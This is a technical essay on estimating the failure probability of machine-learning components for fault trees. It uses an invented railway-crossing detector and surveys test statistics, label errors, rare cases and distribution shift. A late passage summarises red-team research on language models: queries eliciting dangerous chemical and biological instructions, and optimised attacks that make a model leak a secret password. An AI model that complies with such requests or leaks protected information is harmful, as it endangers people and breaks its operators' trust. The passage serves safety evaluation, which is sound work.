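Two 1993 papers on software reliability remain the standard statements of these limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this requirement would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

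Repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough either. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For a neural network, even the trend is doubtful, since each retraining produces a different network.

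Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that seldom receives an input in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They set this case aside because such systems are rarely real-time, but it fits the crossing detector fairly well. With 12 obstructions a year, the detector faces about one demand a month, and a computer that handles ten images a second could process 30 million in 35 days.

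A test set of 30 million obstruction images would be hard to collect. Even with cameras at 10,000 crossings like the invented one, photographing that many obstructions would take 250 years. Staged or simulated obstructions would be quicker to collect, but the test images would then no longer come from the operational profile. Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also determine whether each answer is right. If a person needed ten seconds per picture, labelling 30 million would take more than 80,000 hours.

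Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when engineers treat every other risk numerically. But they also show how much testing a very high reliability target would require. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. A thousand hours without failure thus gives an even chance of surviving the next thousand, and an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ hours without failure.

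Daniels and Tudor note that the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest safety level, but also states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all cases. He adds that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where quantification is possible.

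These limits matter most for a network that has to be extremely reliable on its own. Testing on the crossing's 3,600 obstructions or Pai's 26,393 images is expensive, but a determined developer could do it.

### What prior evidence can add

Bayesian inference combines test results with other evidence about p. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over p that represents what is known before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior makes every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the updated distribution after k errors in n trials has a mean of (k + 1) / (n + 2). This mean is also the probability that the next demand fails, so it can be used directly in the fault tree. For the 50 misses in 1,000, it is 0.051, close to the plain estimate of 0.050. After 3,600 obstructions without a miss, it is 0.00028, while the plain estimate is zero.

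An assessor can claim much lower probabilities only by starting with a prior that already favours them. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who wants to conclude, after only a thousand hours of testing, that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. The observer essentially has to believe this before the test begins. A good record with earlier products doesn't justify that belief. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten and nothing else is known about it, the probability of an eleventh success is only 11/12 by their formula.

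Few assessors could honestly specify a whole prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few probabilities that the evidence supports, then takes the worst result that any prior consistent with them could produce. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the observation that an expert can rarely be certain of a safety claim. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, developed a variant for self-driving cars, for which road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles.

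Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure, before any testing, that the crossing detector's failure probability is at most 0.0001, and will commit to nothing more. The railway wants 95 per cent confidence that it is below 0.00083. The least favourable prior places the 90 per cent exactly at 0.0001 and the other 10 per cent just above 0.00083, where an unacceptable detector is hardest to expose. After n obstructions without a miss, the confidence is

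0.9 × (1 − 0.0001)^n / [0.9 × (1 − 0.0001)^n + 0.1 × (1 − 0.00083)^n].

It reaches 0.95 after about 1,020 obstructions, less than a third of the 3,600 that the rule of three requires. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount, provided that all the tests use the same software version. But if the assessor at the crossing were only 50 per cent sure, reaching 0.95 in the worst case would take about 4,000 obstructions, more than the rule of three requires.

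A single miss reduces the confidence that the method guarantees to zero, however long the testing continues. This is because the assessor's statement allows the 90 per cent to be assigned to a failure probability of exactly zero, which a miss rules out. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) observes that self-driving software can't be expected to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. For a network, an assessor could therefore reasonably also rule out failure probabilities below, say, 0.00001. About 6,300 obstructions with one miss would then be enough, but this is slightly more than the 5,700 needed without any prior, so most of the saving from the prior depends on having no misses.

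Salako and Muhammad (2025) generalize the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They derive the worst-case probability that software will handle its next m demands, given any number of past successes and failures. The method still depends on its assumptions. The authors stress that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be for another, and they cite earlier results that small departures from independence can change the conclusions significantly.

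Another proposal uses subjective logic, which splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one. A common rule calculates these three values by dividing the number of successes, the number of failures and the constant 2 by their total. The night test at the crossing, with 166 detections and 34 misses, gives a belief of 0.82 that the network detects an obstruction, a disbelief of 0.17 and an uncertainty of 0.01. Ten detections out of ten give nearly the same belief, 0.83, but no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.17. The notation therefore distinguishes a network known to be mediocre from one that has barely been tested.

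Pai writes that Burton, Herd and Zacchi used subjective logic in 2024 to judge whether a learned component meets its safety requirements when the evidence is uncertain. He objects that they suggest the approach could help set target values but don't explain how. The approach also doesn't reduce the amount of testing. Under the rule above, the uncertainty would fall to 10⁻⁷ only after 20 million trials.

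An assessor needs separate evidence for the prior, whichever method they use. In the invented crossing example, the network missed 50 of 1,000 obstructions, which does not justify 90 per cent confidence in an error rate of 0.0001.

### When the score has chosen the network

All these calculations assume that the developers chose the network before counting its errors. In practice they try many versions. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, Sandia National Laboratories, 2023) describes developers adjusting the learning algorithm to get the best results on the training and evaluation data. An error rate from that evaluation data is too low on average, because the chosen version did well partly by chance.

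Suppose the crossing's developers trained fifty versions, each with a true miss rate of 0.05, and compared them on 1,000 obstructions. If the versions erred independently, the best would on average show a miss rate of only about 0.035. The exact interval for 35 misses in 1,000 ends at about 0.048, so it would exclude the true rate. Real versions tend to miss obstructions in the same difficult images, so their scores are correlated and the bias from picking the best one is smaller. But the interval does not account for that choice, and the developers would need fresh images to measure the bias.

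A separate test set avoids this bias at first, but the bias can return if the developers look at the result, change the network and test again on the same images, because the earlier result has then influenced the design. Replacing 2/δ with 2m/δ in Pai's formula can correct for this by making the tolerance hold for m versions at once. For 100 versions fixed in advance, the number of images needed rises from 26,393 to about 42,400, which is a modest increase.

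The correction is much larger if each result influences the next version. Even if the developers learn only whether each version passed or failed, 100 rounds can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different sequences of results. Each sequence could have led to a different network, so the same reasoning requires about 267,000 images. This is a worst case, and developers who make sensible changes may do little harm, but the test record should include how often they used the test set and what they learned each time.

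Smith and colleagues recommend an evaluation team that is independent of the developers and, if available, data from the place of use. An analyst who receives a test error without its history can't tell whether the test set was used once, after development ended, or many times during development.

### When the labels are wrong

More images don't help against wrong labels. If a share η of the labels in a two-way test are wrong at random, a network with a true error rate p shows an error rate of

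p + η − 2pη.

If a fraction η of the test labels is wrong, a perfect network would have a measured error rate of η, so label errors limit how low an error rate the test can measure. For example, if one label in a hundred is wrong, a perfect detector would not score below 0.01, however large the test set.

Labelling errors can distort the miss rate far more, because obstructions are the smaller group. Suppose that 45 of the 1,000 images labelled "blocked" at the crossing really show clear track, which means that only half a per cent of the clear images were mislabelled. If the network correctly answered "clear" for all 45, the test wrongly counted them as misses. The true count would be 5 misses in 955 obstructions, a miss rate of 0.005 instead of 0.05.

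Mistakes in the other direction are harder to find. If ten obstructed images are labeled "clear" and the network missed the same obstructions, the test counted ten successes. With correct labels, the miss rate would be 60 in 1,010, or 0.059. These ten images are among the 8,850 on which the network and the label agree. Developers naturally recheck the images on which the two disagree, but that can only remove errors from the count. A fair audit also has to include a random sample of the images on which they agree.

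For some components, even a careful person can't tell the correct label from the image. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers a monitor that can intervene in a car's driving. If the car brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Assessors have to work out what would have happened without braking, usually by simulation, so the label depends on the simulator. The paper's statistical model treats the labels as correct and leaves out their uncertainty.

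Wrong labels matter more as the target gets stricter. If one in a thousand of the 3,600 obstruction images needed at the crossing were mislabeled and showed clear track, a flawless detector would be counted as missing three or four obstructions and would fail the test.

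## Which errors count, and what about rare cases?

Even a large test with perfect labels gives the wrong failure probability if the analyst counts the wrong errors. The crossing's fault tree contains the event "detector reports 'clear' while the crossing is blocked". This event can't occur on an image of an empty crossing, so false alarms don't count. The network missed the obstruction in 50 of the 1,000 images that had one, so the entry should be 50/1,000 = 0.05. Using this entry instead of the test error of 0.02 raises the predicted accidents from 0.024 to 12 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.060 a year, or one every 17 years.

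### Accuracy depends on the mix of test images

For a detector with two answers, the test error is a weighted average of two rates:

test error = π × m + (1 − π) × f,

where π is the share of test images that show an obstruction, m is the miss rate and f is the false alarm rate, the share of clear images that the network labels "blocked". At the crossing this is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.0167 = 0.02. The developers set π when they assemble the test set, so they can change the test error without touching the network.

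Suppose they add 90,000 easy pictures of an empty crossing in good light, and the network gets all of them right. It now makes 200 errors in 100,000 images, for a test error of 0.002 and an accuracy of 99.8 per cent. An analyst who enters 0.002 would predict one accident in about 400 years. But the network still misses 50 obstructions in 1,000, so the prediction should still be one in 17 years. A program that labels every image "clear" would be 99 per cent accurate on the enlarged set but would miss every obstruction.

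The developers might instead report misses as a share of all the original images, 50/10,000 = 0.005. That number is valid, but it doesn't belong in this tree because it already reflects how rare obstructions are in the test set. The tree accounts for how rare they are in use through the rate of 12 obstructions a year. Using 0.005 in the tree would therefore count their rarity twice and predict 0.006 accidents a year, a tenth of the right figure.

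### False alarms need their own event

A false alarm at the crossing stops a train unnecessarily, so it belongs in a second fault tree with a different top event. Its basic event is "detector reports 'blocked' while the crossing is clear", with a probability of 150/9,000, or about 0.017. If the detector checks the crossing before each of 20 trains a day (another invented number), it would cause about 122 needless stops a year.

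Keeping the two events apart matters most when the developers adjust the detector. Suppose they raise the confidence score above which it reports an obstruction, and the false alarms in the test fall from 150 to 60 while the misses rise from 50 to 100. The test error improves from 0.020 to 0.016 and the needless stops fall to about 49 a year, but the predicted accidents double to 0.12 a year. Choosing the threshold by accuracy would treat a collision and a delayed train as equally bad. Yuhas and Easwaran point out that once a network has scored a test set, designers can compute its errors at many thresholds without running it again, so it is easy to choose the threshold by severity-weighted risk instead.

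False alarms can also affect the first tree. The detector would raise 122 false alarms a year and about 11 correct ones, so more than nine in ten would be false. If the railway lets the signaller override an alarm, the analyst has to add an event for overriding a correct one, and a very low probability for that event would be optimistic.

### Networks with more than two answers

Dong and colleagues demonstrate their reliability method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, a maker of railway equipment. The task is to train a network on points in a square, each with one of two labels, and then give an upper bound on the probability that it misclassifies the next random point. If the points stand for traffic lights, reading red as green is a safety-critical error, while reading green as red only affects performance because the vehicle stops unnecessarily. They note this distinction but, for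 brevity, count both errors together. With their method, they estimate the misclassification probability at about 0.0049, while the plain test error is 0.018.

The combined figure is still some use to a safety analyst, because the probability that the next light is red and the network reads it as green can't exceed the probability of any error. But a fault tree that already contains the event "light is red" needs the probability of an error given a red light, which can be much higher. If half the lights are red, a combined figure of 0.0049 means the error rate on red lights could be as high as 0.0098. If one in ten is red, it could be as high as 0.049.

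For the same reason, a high error rate can be harmless. The speed-sign network described earlier gets every 80 sign wrong. If it reads them all as 50, the train runs late but nobody is in danger, so the entry for "network reads a limit that is too high" would be zero. A different network that misreads 30 as 80 once in a thousand signs has a tenth of the first network's error rate on the first line but is far more dangerous.

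With many labels, somebody has to go through the possible confusions. The underwater robot in the case study by Dong and colleagues must recognise six objects, including a pipe, a gas tank and its own docking cage. It can mistake one object for another in 30 ways, and it can also miss an object entirely. They identify the errors that matter with a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry in which engineers apply guide words such as "too late", "wrong value" and "no value" to each flow of data in the system. For example, a misclassification can send a wrong value from the object detector to the route planner, and the consequences include a collision or a failed inspection. Each chain from cause to consequence then becomes a path through the fault tree. One remedy they list is a minimum reliability for critical objects, which can't be checked using an accuracy averaged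 over all six.

### Averages that hide a bad subgroup

The miss rate is an average too. At the crossing, the network misses 16 of 800 obstructions by day (0.02) and 34 of 200 by night (0.17). If the analyst gives day and night separate branches, with the same signaller in both, the tree predicts

12 × 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.1 + 12 × 0.2 × 0.17 × 0.1 = 0.019 + 0.041 = 0.060 accidents a year.

The total hasn't changed, since a fifth of the obstructions in use are assumed to occur at night, as in the test. But two thirds of the predicted accidents happen at night, and a lamp over the crossing might prevent more accidents than another year of training the network.

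The analyst could only do this because somebody had recorded the time of day. Medical imaging researchers use the term "hidden stratification" for subgroups that the labels don't distinguish. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) explains that a label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edges, which look different and have different consequences for the patient. The study measured the effect in three ways: by adding the missing finer labels, by searching a network's errors for common features, and by grouping the images with an algorithm. It found performance differences of up to 20 per cent on clinically important subsets.

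More recent work has found that the problem is hard to detect. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures in medical imaging often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic subgroups, which don't always match the information developers have about their images. For example, a network may rely on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) reviews the usual detection methods and their limits. Splitting the data by recorded attributes can't reveal an unrecorded one. Detectors for unusual images find stark outliers but overlook subtle differences in how a machine took the image. Grouping images by the network's internal representation can miss the difference that causes the errors, because training teaches the network to ignore irrelevant variation and the representation may not include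 that difference.

High error on a subgroup can also go unnoticed because the test set contains few examples of it. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6 per cent of one collection of photographs used to test face analysis and 86.2 per cent of another. On the second, a program that made errors on a quarter of darker-skinned faces and on no others would have a test error of only 0.035. To test three commercial gender classifiers, they introduced a new collection balanced by gender and skin type. Balancing is a good way to find a weak subgroup, but the overall error on a balanced set no longer estimates the error in use.

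Suppose that 60 of the 800 daytime obstructions at the crossing were cyclists, that nobody labelled them as such, and that the network missed 12 of them. It would miss one cyclist in five but only about one in 185 of the other daytime obstructions, and the daytime average of 0.02 would not show the difference. The developers could go back and label cyclists, then weather, clothing and the position of the sun, but the groups would soon become tiny. Dividing the 200 night-time obstructions among five types of obstruction and four kinds of weather leaves an average of ten images per group, and an error rate from ten images has a very wide interval.

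### Obstructions that the test set lacks

Some groups have no test images at all. Let 2 per cent of the obstructions at the crossing be farm animals, which the test set lacks, and let the network miss half of them. Its miss rate in use is then

0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.059,

and the predicted accidents rise from 0.060 to about 0.071 a year. For a component this weak, the correction is modest. For a detector that missed one ordinary obstruction in 10,000, the animals would raise the failure probability a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0101.

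If the developers had drawn their 1,000 obstructions at random from those that occur in use, the chance of drawing no animals, which make up 2 per cent, would have been 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, about two in a billion. So either they collected the images in a way that left animals out, or the 2 per cent consists of many types of obstruction, each very rare.

Random sampling doesn't solve the problem of many rare types of obstruction. If there are 200 rare types, such as a fallen tree, a hot-air balloon or a piano, and each makes up one obstruction in 10,000, then each has a 90 per cent chance of being absent from a test of 1,000 obstructions. About 181 types will be absent, and those absent types together make up 1.8 per cent of the obstructions the detector will face.

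The developers can estimate that share without knowing how many types exist. The method comes from Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953:

share of demands of an unseen type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of draws).

To see why, take one image out of the test set and ask whether its type appears among the remaining ones. If the type occurred exactly once, it doesn't, and this image would have been a surprise to someone who had seen only the others. The share of test images that would have been surprises in this sense is therefore a fair estimate of the chance that the next image will be one. In the example, about 18 of the 200 rare types turn up exactly once, so the estimate is 18/1,000 = 0.018, which matches the true share. (A count of 18 is itself uncertain by about a quarter.)

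The Good-Turing estimate gives the share of cases that belong to unseen types, but not how often the network misses them. In the worst case, missing them all would add 0.018 to the failure probability, more than 20 times the railway's target of 0.0008.

The 18 obstructions of a type seen only once offer a better guess, because they are the closest thing the developers have to a sample of the unseen types. If the network missed nine of them, it will probably miss about half of the obstructions of unseen types too. Those nine misses are already among the 50. A random test therefore gives the right miss rate on average, even though it contains no picture of most rare types, and the analyst should not add a further correction. The farm animal calculation applies to types that the collection left out.

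The estimate depends on what counts as a type. It will be zero if the developers sort obstructions into vehicles, people and everything else, because no type will appear just once, and one if they treat every picture as its own type. The useful division lies somewhere between, where the network treats the members of a type alike, but it isn't obvious how a person could find it by looking at the pictures.

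### Collecting the network's own classes

In their coupon-collector test for the driverless freight train, Gleirscher and colleagues propose using the network to divide images into classes. Two images that the network classifies as "obstacle" belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the output switching to "clear" along the way, and to different classes otherwise. They cite a mathematical method for computing these classes from a smooth approximation of the network.

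The testers draw pictures until they have seen every class, as described earlier. If there are ℓ classes and a random picture falls into class i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

E(X) = ∫ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × … × (1 − e^(−p_ℓx))] dx, for x from 0 to infinity.

If pictures arrive at random at an average of one per unit of time, the product is the probability that all the classes have appeared, and the expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one has not. Seeing all of fifty equally common classes takes about 225 draws on average. If one of the fifty makes up a thousandth of the pictures, the average rises to about 1,020, and nearly all of those draws are spent waiting for that class.

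Next, the testers add a hypothetical class of obstacles that the network fails to recognise, with probability p_u. They multiply the other probabilities by 1 − p_u so that the total remains one, then calculate how many more pictures they must draw to see every class, including the hypothetical one, with high probability. If they draw that many and find no obstacle outside the known classes, they conclude with the chosen confidence that no such class exists. If a substantial number of pictures fit no known class, they retrain the network on more examples and start again with new classes.

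The conclusion requires a large database of obstacles on tracks and a way to draw pictures from it independently. The database also has to contain the obstacles that trains meet, in roughly the right proportions. If it has no picture of a fallen tree on the line, no sample drawn from it will include one. The testers also choose p_u, and the test can rule out only blind spots of that size or larger.

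The authors don't discuss a further difficulty with the coupon-collector test, which is designed to show that every picture fits a class. Every picture in the database shows an obstacle, so a picture that fits no class is a miss. Their risk calculation assumes that a channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles, so about one in 25 pictures drawn would fit no class. Such a channel could hardly pass the test, which is suited to a much better detector than the one in the calculation.

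Classes are also less uniform than their names suggest, so seeing the network detect one tractor is rather weak evidence that it will detect the next. Gleirscher and colleagues recommend searching first for adversarial examples, pairs of images that look alike to a person although the network gets only one of them right. In their example, two similar vehicles stand on a level crossing and the network detects only one.

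### Looking for failures on purpose

Instead of waiting for rare cases, testers can seek them out and correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If the testers draw from a distribution Q that favours inputs likely to cause failures, instead of from the operational profile P, they can rewrite the sum of P(x) × e(x) that defines the failure probability as

p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × e(x),

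and estimate it by giving each error they find the weight P(x)/Q(x).

Suppose that one obstruction in 1,000 at the crossing occurs in dense fog. A random test of 1,000 obstructions would contain about one such case, too few to estimate the network's miss rate in fog. The testers instead make 500 of the 1,000 test images foggy, and the network misses the obstruction in 200 of them. Each of these misses has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so fog adds 200 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0004 to the failure probability. If dense fog is really ten times as common as assumed, it adds ten times as much. Importance sampling also can't help with failures the testers didn't think to look for, because Q won't make those inputs any more likely than P does.

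A related technique, multilevel splitting, estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. Dong and colleagues use it to estimate how often small changes to an image cause an error. The program generates many altered images, keeps the 10% that came closest to an error, makes new variants of those and repeats the process. A one-in-a-million probability can then be estimated in six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At 1,000 samples a step, that takes 6,000 samples, while plain sampling would need millions.

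In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) accept that both techniques can be accurate but warn that they work by causing many failures, which may be dangerous during an evaluation if the failures are severe. There is no such danger when the test uses stored photographs of a crossing, but there may be when it involves an AI system that can act in the world.

### Forecasting from near misses

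The remaining option is to extrapolate from inputs on which the system nearly failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this with language models. Developers may test a model on thousands of queries before the public sends it billions.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. This probability replaces e(x) in the formula for the failure probability, so the value for each query can lie between 0 and 1. Testers then have something to measure even when they see no failures, because some queries are much more likely to produce one than others.

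The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). It then takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line to them against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extending the line gives the expected score of the worst query in a much larger set. The straight-line assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

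In an invented example, −ln p is 16 for the worst query in 100 and 8 for the worst in 1,000. The elicitation probabilities p are then about 0.0000001 and 0.0003, so a test of 1,000 queries would probably show no failure. If −ln p keeps halving with every tenfold increase in queries, it will be 4 at 10,000 and 2 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then elicit the behaviour about 13 per cent of the time.

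Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to Claude models from 2024 to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

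An analyst with a fault tree would care more about another of their forecasts, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. The average error in this forecast was about 0.8 powers of ten, or a factor of six. That is poor for most measurements, but the *Fault Tree Handbook* gives a tenfold range for the probability that a diesel generator fails to start.

They also show that a system can be unsafe even when no single query is likely to cause a failure. With 100,000 independent queries, each with a failure probability of 0.00001, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent.

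The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in use. Even when this is true, the forecasts can fail badly, as Schwarzer and Niekum show in a paper first titled *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*. The paper splits the forecast's error into parts. One part is noise, which usually makes the forecast too high. Another comes from any bend in what should be a straight line, and can make the forecast too high or too low. The last arises when the test happens to lack a rare kind of input that occurs in use, and it always makes the forecast too low.

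In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a language model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32 per cent of the prompts are specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. When the test contains none, the line through the highest test scores describes only the ordinary attempts. Schwarzer and Niekum designed this experiment to make the forecast fail, but they found the same error with real prompts that users had sent to a chatbot and that had been marked as toxic. For all eleven models, the forecast of the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word was too low. The earlier study's forecasts were seldom too low, perhaps because its queries were more alike, since another model had written them from a standard instruction for each substance.

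If the scores on common inputs carry little information about the rare ones, no formula that uses only the common scores can predict the rest. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the second from the first, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. This training could also make a model predictable by making it worse. In a trial without safeguards, the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5, so their main method blocks any adjustment that directly raises a prompt's risk score. With that rule, training cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in the password game and also made leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of about three.

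The training works because the large set contains the rare kinds of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on new prompts of the kinds they had trained on. The crossing's developers could apply the same idea by scoring how close the network came to answering "clear" when something was on the rails, but they would first need pictures of farm animals.

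## What if the field supplies different inputs from the test set?

Even if the developers of the invented crossing detector photographed farm animals, their test could still give the wrong miss rate, because the test images also have to occur in the right proportions. The calculations so far assumed that a fifth of the obstructions in use occur at night, as in the test. Suppose the railway's records show that at this crossing half of them do. The network still misses 0.02 of obstructions by day and 0.17 by night, but its miss rate for the tested types of obstruction is now

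0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.095,

nearly twice the 0.05 found in the test. If 2 per cent of the obstructions are farm animals and the network misses half of those, the miss rate becomes 0.98 × 0.095 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.103. The fault tree then predicts 12 × 0.103 × 0.1 = 0.124 accidents a year, or one every eight years. That is five times the 0.024 that the analyst calculated from the test error.

Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the distribution of the test data and the operational profile. Such a shift can develop over years of use, but this one exists from the day the railway switches the detector on.

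The calculation follows a general formula. A stratum is a subset of inputs that share a condition, such as night images. If stratum s makes up a share w_s of the inputs in the field and the network errs on a share e_s of them, then

field error = Σ w_s × e_s,

where the sum runs over all the strata. The test can supply the e_s, but the w_s have to come from the place of use.

### Which differences reweighting can repair

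To correct for the night-time share, the developers don't need new pictures. They can weight the test images as in importance sampling, by each stratum's share in the field divided by its share in the test. A miss by day then counts as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 misses and a miss at night as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The total is (16 × 0.625 + 34 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 0.095, as before. Whether this reweighting works depends on what has changed:

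| What differs in the field | Example at the crossing | Can reweighting repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tested conditions | Half the obstructions occur at night, not a fifth | Yes, if the analyst knows the new shares |
| Frequency of each correct answer | Far fewer than a tenth of the images show an obstruction | Yes, and the miss rate needs no correction |
| Conditions missing from the test | Farm animals | No, there are no test images to weight |
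| Correct answer for the same image | A disused second track reopens | No, somebody has to relabel the images |

The share of blocked images affects the test error but not the miss rate, as the extra pictures of an empty crossing showed. The detector checks the crossing before 7,300 trains a year, and the crossing is blocked at 12 of those checks. With the original mix of day and night, the detector's overall error on them would be 0.0167, nearly all of it false alarms.

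The disused second track is a harder case. Suppose that 40 of the 9,000 images labelled "clear" show a car standing on it, and that the network answers "clear" for all 40. When the railway reopens the track, those correct answers become misses, and the miss rate on the same images rises from 0.05 to 90/1,040 = 0.087.

Reweighting also works only if the test images in each stratum resemble the field images in that stratum. If the developers took their night images under street lamps and the crossing has none, 0.17 is the wrong miss rate for the crossing at night, and changing the weights won't correct it. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because the reweighted miss rate depends mostly on 200 night images. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.12.

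An analyst who doesn't know the night-time share can still calculate a range for the miss rate. If the share is between 0.4 and 0.6, the miss rate for tested types is between 0.08 and 0.11, and it can't exceed 0.17 for any mix of day and night. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) proposes a similar approach for research data, in which developers would divide a task into scenarios, state the harm possible in each, and train a network to keep the risk tolerable over a range of scenario frequencies. It warns that a network trained this way may be too conservative to perform well.

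### Copying a test set as closely as possible

The difference between test and field inputs is easy to identify at the crossing. But networks can lose accuracy even when researchers try hard to avoid any difference, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues found in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They made new test sets for ImageNet, which contains photographs of a thousand kinds of object, and CIFAR-10, which contains very small images of ten kinds. Researchers had used both collections for about ten years to compare image classifiers.

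For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period as the original images. They showed paid workers grids of 48 candidates and asked them to pick out those that showed a given object, using instructions modelled on the original instructions. They then chose 10,000 images that workers had selected about as often as the original images, and removed any that were wrongly labelled.

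When Recht and colleagues tested networks on new images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10, whose new test set had 2,000 images. Chance could explain only about one point. Researchers had also been tuning networks to the original test sets for years. If that reuse had caused the drop, the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least, and the ranking of the networks barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, although they could not rule out that reuse had caused about the same loss in every network.

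They then made two further ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, changing only how often workers had to have selected an image:

| How Recht and colleagues chose the images | Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 70 per cent of workers selected the image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
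| The ten most often selected images of each kind | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels and came from the same source, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between them. Removing images that people find unclear from a test set could unintentionally have a similar effect. In use at a level crossing, the network would still have to classify the unclear images that the camera captures.

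It is tempting to conclude that better networks make the problem go away, since they lose fewer points. A fault tree uses errors, however, and the ratio of new to old error moves the other way. For three of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the published accuracies give:

| Classifier | Original error | New error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, an older method | 0.144 | 0.269 | 1.9 |
| VGG, a widely used network | 0.070 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
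| The most accurate network | 0.016 | 0.045 | 2.8 |

The pattern is clearer on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the point on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has that share of the area below it. On this scale, all seven CIFAR-10 classifiers that Recht and colleagues list in their main comparison drop by between 0.42 and 0.47. They offer a simple model that would produce this pattern, in which each image has a difficulty, each network has a skill, and the new images are harder by a constant amount.

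If the same drop of 0.45 applied to a network with a test error of 0.0001, its error on the new images would be about 0.0005, five times as high. Nobody has shown that the pattern holds at error rates this low; the best network in the experiment erred on 1.6 per cent of images. Still, doubling a very small test error may not be enough to allow for shift.

### How well test accuracy predicts field accuracy

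Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked how widely this regularity holds. They trained more than 3,000 classifiers, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on data like its training data and on data from elsewhere. They plotted one accuracy against the other on the probit scale and used R² to measure how closely the points followed a straight line. R² is 1 if the line fits exactly and 0 if it accounts for none of the variation.

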